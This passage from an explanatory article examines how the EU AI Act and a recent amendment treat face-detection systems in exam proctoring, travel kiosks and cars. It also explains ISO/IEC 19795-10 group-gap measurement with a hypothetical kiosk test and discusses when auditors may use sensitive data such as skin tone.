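| Kiosk that matches a traveller to a passport | Unclear for border control, probably not for an airline | Possibly Annex III, point 7(d) | Only if high-risk |
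| Pedestrian detector for automatic braking | Yes | Article 6(1) and Annex I, Section B | Not directly |

Exam monitoring is the clearest case. Point 3(d) covers systems that monitor students and detect prohibited behaviour during tests, and the draft includes remote exams and recordings that somebody reviews later. Proctorio leaves the final decision to an examiner, but its software would still be in the category because human involvement doesn't change a system's purpose.

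A provider can claim an exemption for a system that performs only a narrow procedural task. The draft's example is an identity check during a test, which qualifies because a human proctor decides whether the student may continue. That reasoning fits Proctorio's entry check less well, since a student whose face the check can't find has to wait for a support agent to override it. Systems that profile people can't use the exemption either, and ranking students by how suspicious their recordings look might count as profiling.

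The European Commission treats linked components as one system if their combined output materially influences a decision about a person. A face detector that produces "missing from frame" flags would therefore be covered as part of the exam software, even though face detection alone isn't on the list of exam uses. The same detector would not be covered in a general-purpose image library.

The Act also lets bodies that enforce equality law obtain a provider's documentation through the national market surveillance authority. That could have helped in the Dutch complaint, where the company's outside study wasn't public.

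Point 1(a) of Annex III, one of two provisions that matter for a travel kiosk, covers remote biometric identification, or identifying people without their active involvement by comparing their biometric data with a database. A border gate that compares a traveller's face only with the photo in their passport chip is not covered, according to the draft, but a gate that also compares the face with a criminal database is.

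Point 7(d) covers systems that public authorities, or companies acting for them, use to detect, recognise or identify people in border control. A system that only detects people can be covered. The European Commission gives the example of a system that finds people hidden in vehicles and prompts further checks without identifying anyone.

However, point 7(d) excludes the verification of travel documents. The draft's examples of such verification are checks on the document itself, such as its chip, ink or signature, and none involves comparing the holder's face with the photo. A kiosk that makes this comparison could reasonably be called either a document check or a system for recognising people. An airline's own boarding kiosk would normally be outside point 7(d) because it doesn't serve border control. So these kiosks may never have to meet Article 10, even though some of the best evidence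 of a detection gap comes from this kind of product.

A car's pedestrian detector comes under the Act through a different provision, Article 6(1), which covers safety components of products that need outside approval before sale, as cars do. A component counts as a safety component if it is meant to prevent or reduce risks to people, or if its failure would endanger them, and a detector that triggers the brakes meets both tests.

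But most of the Act, including Article 10, doesn't apply directly to motor vehicles, which are in Section B of Annex I. Instead, the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new technical rules for vehicles. The amendment gives the Commission until August 2028 to have equivalent rules in place for machinery, but sets no such deadline for cars. The AI Act itself doesn't require carmakers to compare miss rates for children and adults, though future vehicle rules could.

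### How ISO/IEC 19795-10 measures differences

The AI Act does not specify how to measure performance gaps between groups. For biometric systems, the international standard ISO/IEC 19795-10 (ISO, 2024) lists five aspects of performance that can vary between groups.

| Measure | Meaning at a face kiosk |
|---|---|
| Failure-to-enrol rate | Share of people for whom the system can't create a stored reference |
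| Failure-to-acquire rate | Share of attempts that end without a usable face image |
| Shift in comparison scores | Whether one group's photos tend to score higher or lower when compared |
| Recognition error rates | False matches between different people, and failures to match two photos of the same person |
| Response and processing time | How long the system takes |

Missed faces show up in the failure-to-acquire rate. Processing time can also help, because a face that the detector finds only on the third attempt may not count as a failure.

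Testers estimate these rates separately for each group and compare them. They can define the groups by demographic membership, such as self-reported race or sex, or by phenotypic (physical) traits, such as skin lightness. The standard also covers how to report the tests, including their statistical uncertainty and the thresholds used. Testers don't need detailed knowledge of the algorithm, so the method can work on a commercial product whose inner workings are hidden, but ISO requires specific knowledge of the demographic make-up of the population concerned.

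In a hypothetical test, 1,000 volunteers each make one attempt at a kiosk. Staff have measured the volunteers' skin lightness and left the kiosk on the settings it uses at the airport.

| Skin lightness | People | No usable image | Failure to acquire | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter | 500 | 5 | 1.0% | 0.4% to 2.3% |
| Medium | 300 | 6 | 2.0% | 0.9% to 4.3% |
| Darker | 200 | 16 | 8.0% | 5.0% to 12.6% |
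| Everyone | 1,000 | 27 | 2.7% | 1.9% to 3.9% |

The overall failure rate is 2.7%, but the rate for the darker group is 7 percentage points higher than for the lighter group. Allowing for the sample sizes, the true gap is probably between about 4 and 12 points. The darker group's rate is eight times the lighter group's, but that ratio is much less certain and could range from about 3 to 22, because it depends on only five failures among lighter-skinned people. The difference between the medium and lighter groups could easily be due to chance.

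Suppose the kiosk then compares each usable image with the person's passport photo and wrongly rejects 5 lighter-skinned, 3 medium-skinned and 2 darker-skinned people. The rejection rate at this step is about 1% in every group, so a company that reported only matching errors would appear to have no gap. The full rate of failed attempts is

total failure rate = failure to acquire + (1 − failure to acquire) × wrong rejection rate

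which gives 2% for the lighter group, 3% for the medium group and 9% for the darker group.

A useful report on this kiosk would give all these rates for each group, along with the group sizes, the ranges, how staff measured skin lightness, and the kiosk's thresholds. If the report left out the thresholds, a company could loosen its detector or quality check for the test, report few failures, and tighten it again before selling the product.

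The standard covers how to estimate and report differences between groups, so a product can follow it and still have a large gap. It doesn't cover pedestrian detectors, which don't recognise anybody, or exam software that checks only whether a face is present, although testers of that software could use its calculation. The standard may soon change. DIN's *ISO/IEC AWI 19795-10*, an entry in the German standards body's project list, shows that a revision began in January 2025, three months after the standard was published.

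Using ISO/IEC 19795-10 doesn't prove compliance with the AI Act. The Act presumes that a system complies if it follows the relevant harmonised standards, which are European standards listed in the EU's Official Journal. An ISO standard doesn't automatically become a harmonised standard.

### May an auditor record race or skin tone?

To compare groups, testers have to know which group each person belongs to. EU data protection law restricts the use of this information when it falls into "special categories", which include racial or ethnic origin, religious beliefs and health, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*. Age and sex aren't among them, so there are fewer legal obstacles to auditing those gaps. Skin tone isn't named either, but a skin tone label may reveal ethnic origin and a head covering label may reveal religion, so a cautious company would treat both as sensitive.

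Article 4a lets organisations use sensitive personal data to find and correct bias, but only in exceptional cases and where strictly necessary. It replaces a rule in Article 10 that covered only providers of high-risk systems. The new rule also covers providers of other AI systems and deployers (organisations that use a system), so a university could now rely on it to test its exam software for bias.

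The company must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be enough. It must then limit reuse, secure the data with measures such as replacing names with codes, control who sees it, keep it from other parties, record why it was needed, and delete it once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends.

The last few conditions could make good audits harder. Depending on how regulators interpret "other parties", a provider might be unable to give labelled photos to an outside auditor. The deletion requirement could also prevent a company from testing next year's detector on the same people, as the Gender Shades follow-up did with classifiers. Researchers who neither make nor use the system can't rely on Article 4a. Carmakers may not be able to either, because Article 4a isn't among the few articles that apply to Section B products. Both would need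 another legal basis, such as the consent of the people in the photos.

Defenders of the tight limits worry about creating records that wouldn't otherwise exist. A university that labels every student by race for an audit could later lose the file in a data breach or use it for something else, and students may object to a company guessing their ethnicity from a webcam. In their January 2026 comments on the proposal, the EU's data protection bodies recommended that this use of data continue to be allowed only when strictly necessary, with a clearly limited scope and robust safeguards, the National Law Review reports. The final text keeps the words "strictly necessary".

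Developers can't correct a gap between groups unless they can detect it. The European Union accepted this argument in the amendment's preamble, which calls bias detection and correction a substantial public interest because they protect people from discrimination. In the Dutch complaint, the login records didn't include skin tone, so they couldn't show whether the software failed one group more often.

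Much of this conflict can be avoided when testing detectors. A bank that wants to know whether it refuses more loans to one ethnic group needs information about its actual customers, but a detector can be tested on anyone who stands in front of the camera. The kiosk study used volunteers, so nobody had to record the race of ordinary travellers. The strong privacy objection to labelling every user therefore applies much less to testing people who have agreed to take part.

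Trials with volunteers at a test site can't show how exam software performs in students' bedrooms, with their own lamps and webcams. To find out, a university would have to ask some of its students to take part, as the Louisville researchers did. EU law requires consent to be freely given, so students would have to be able to refuse without any effect on their exams.
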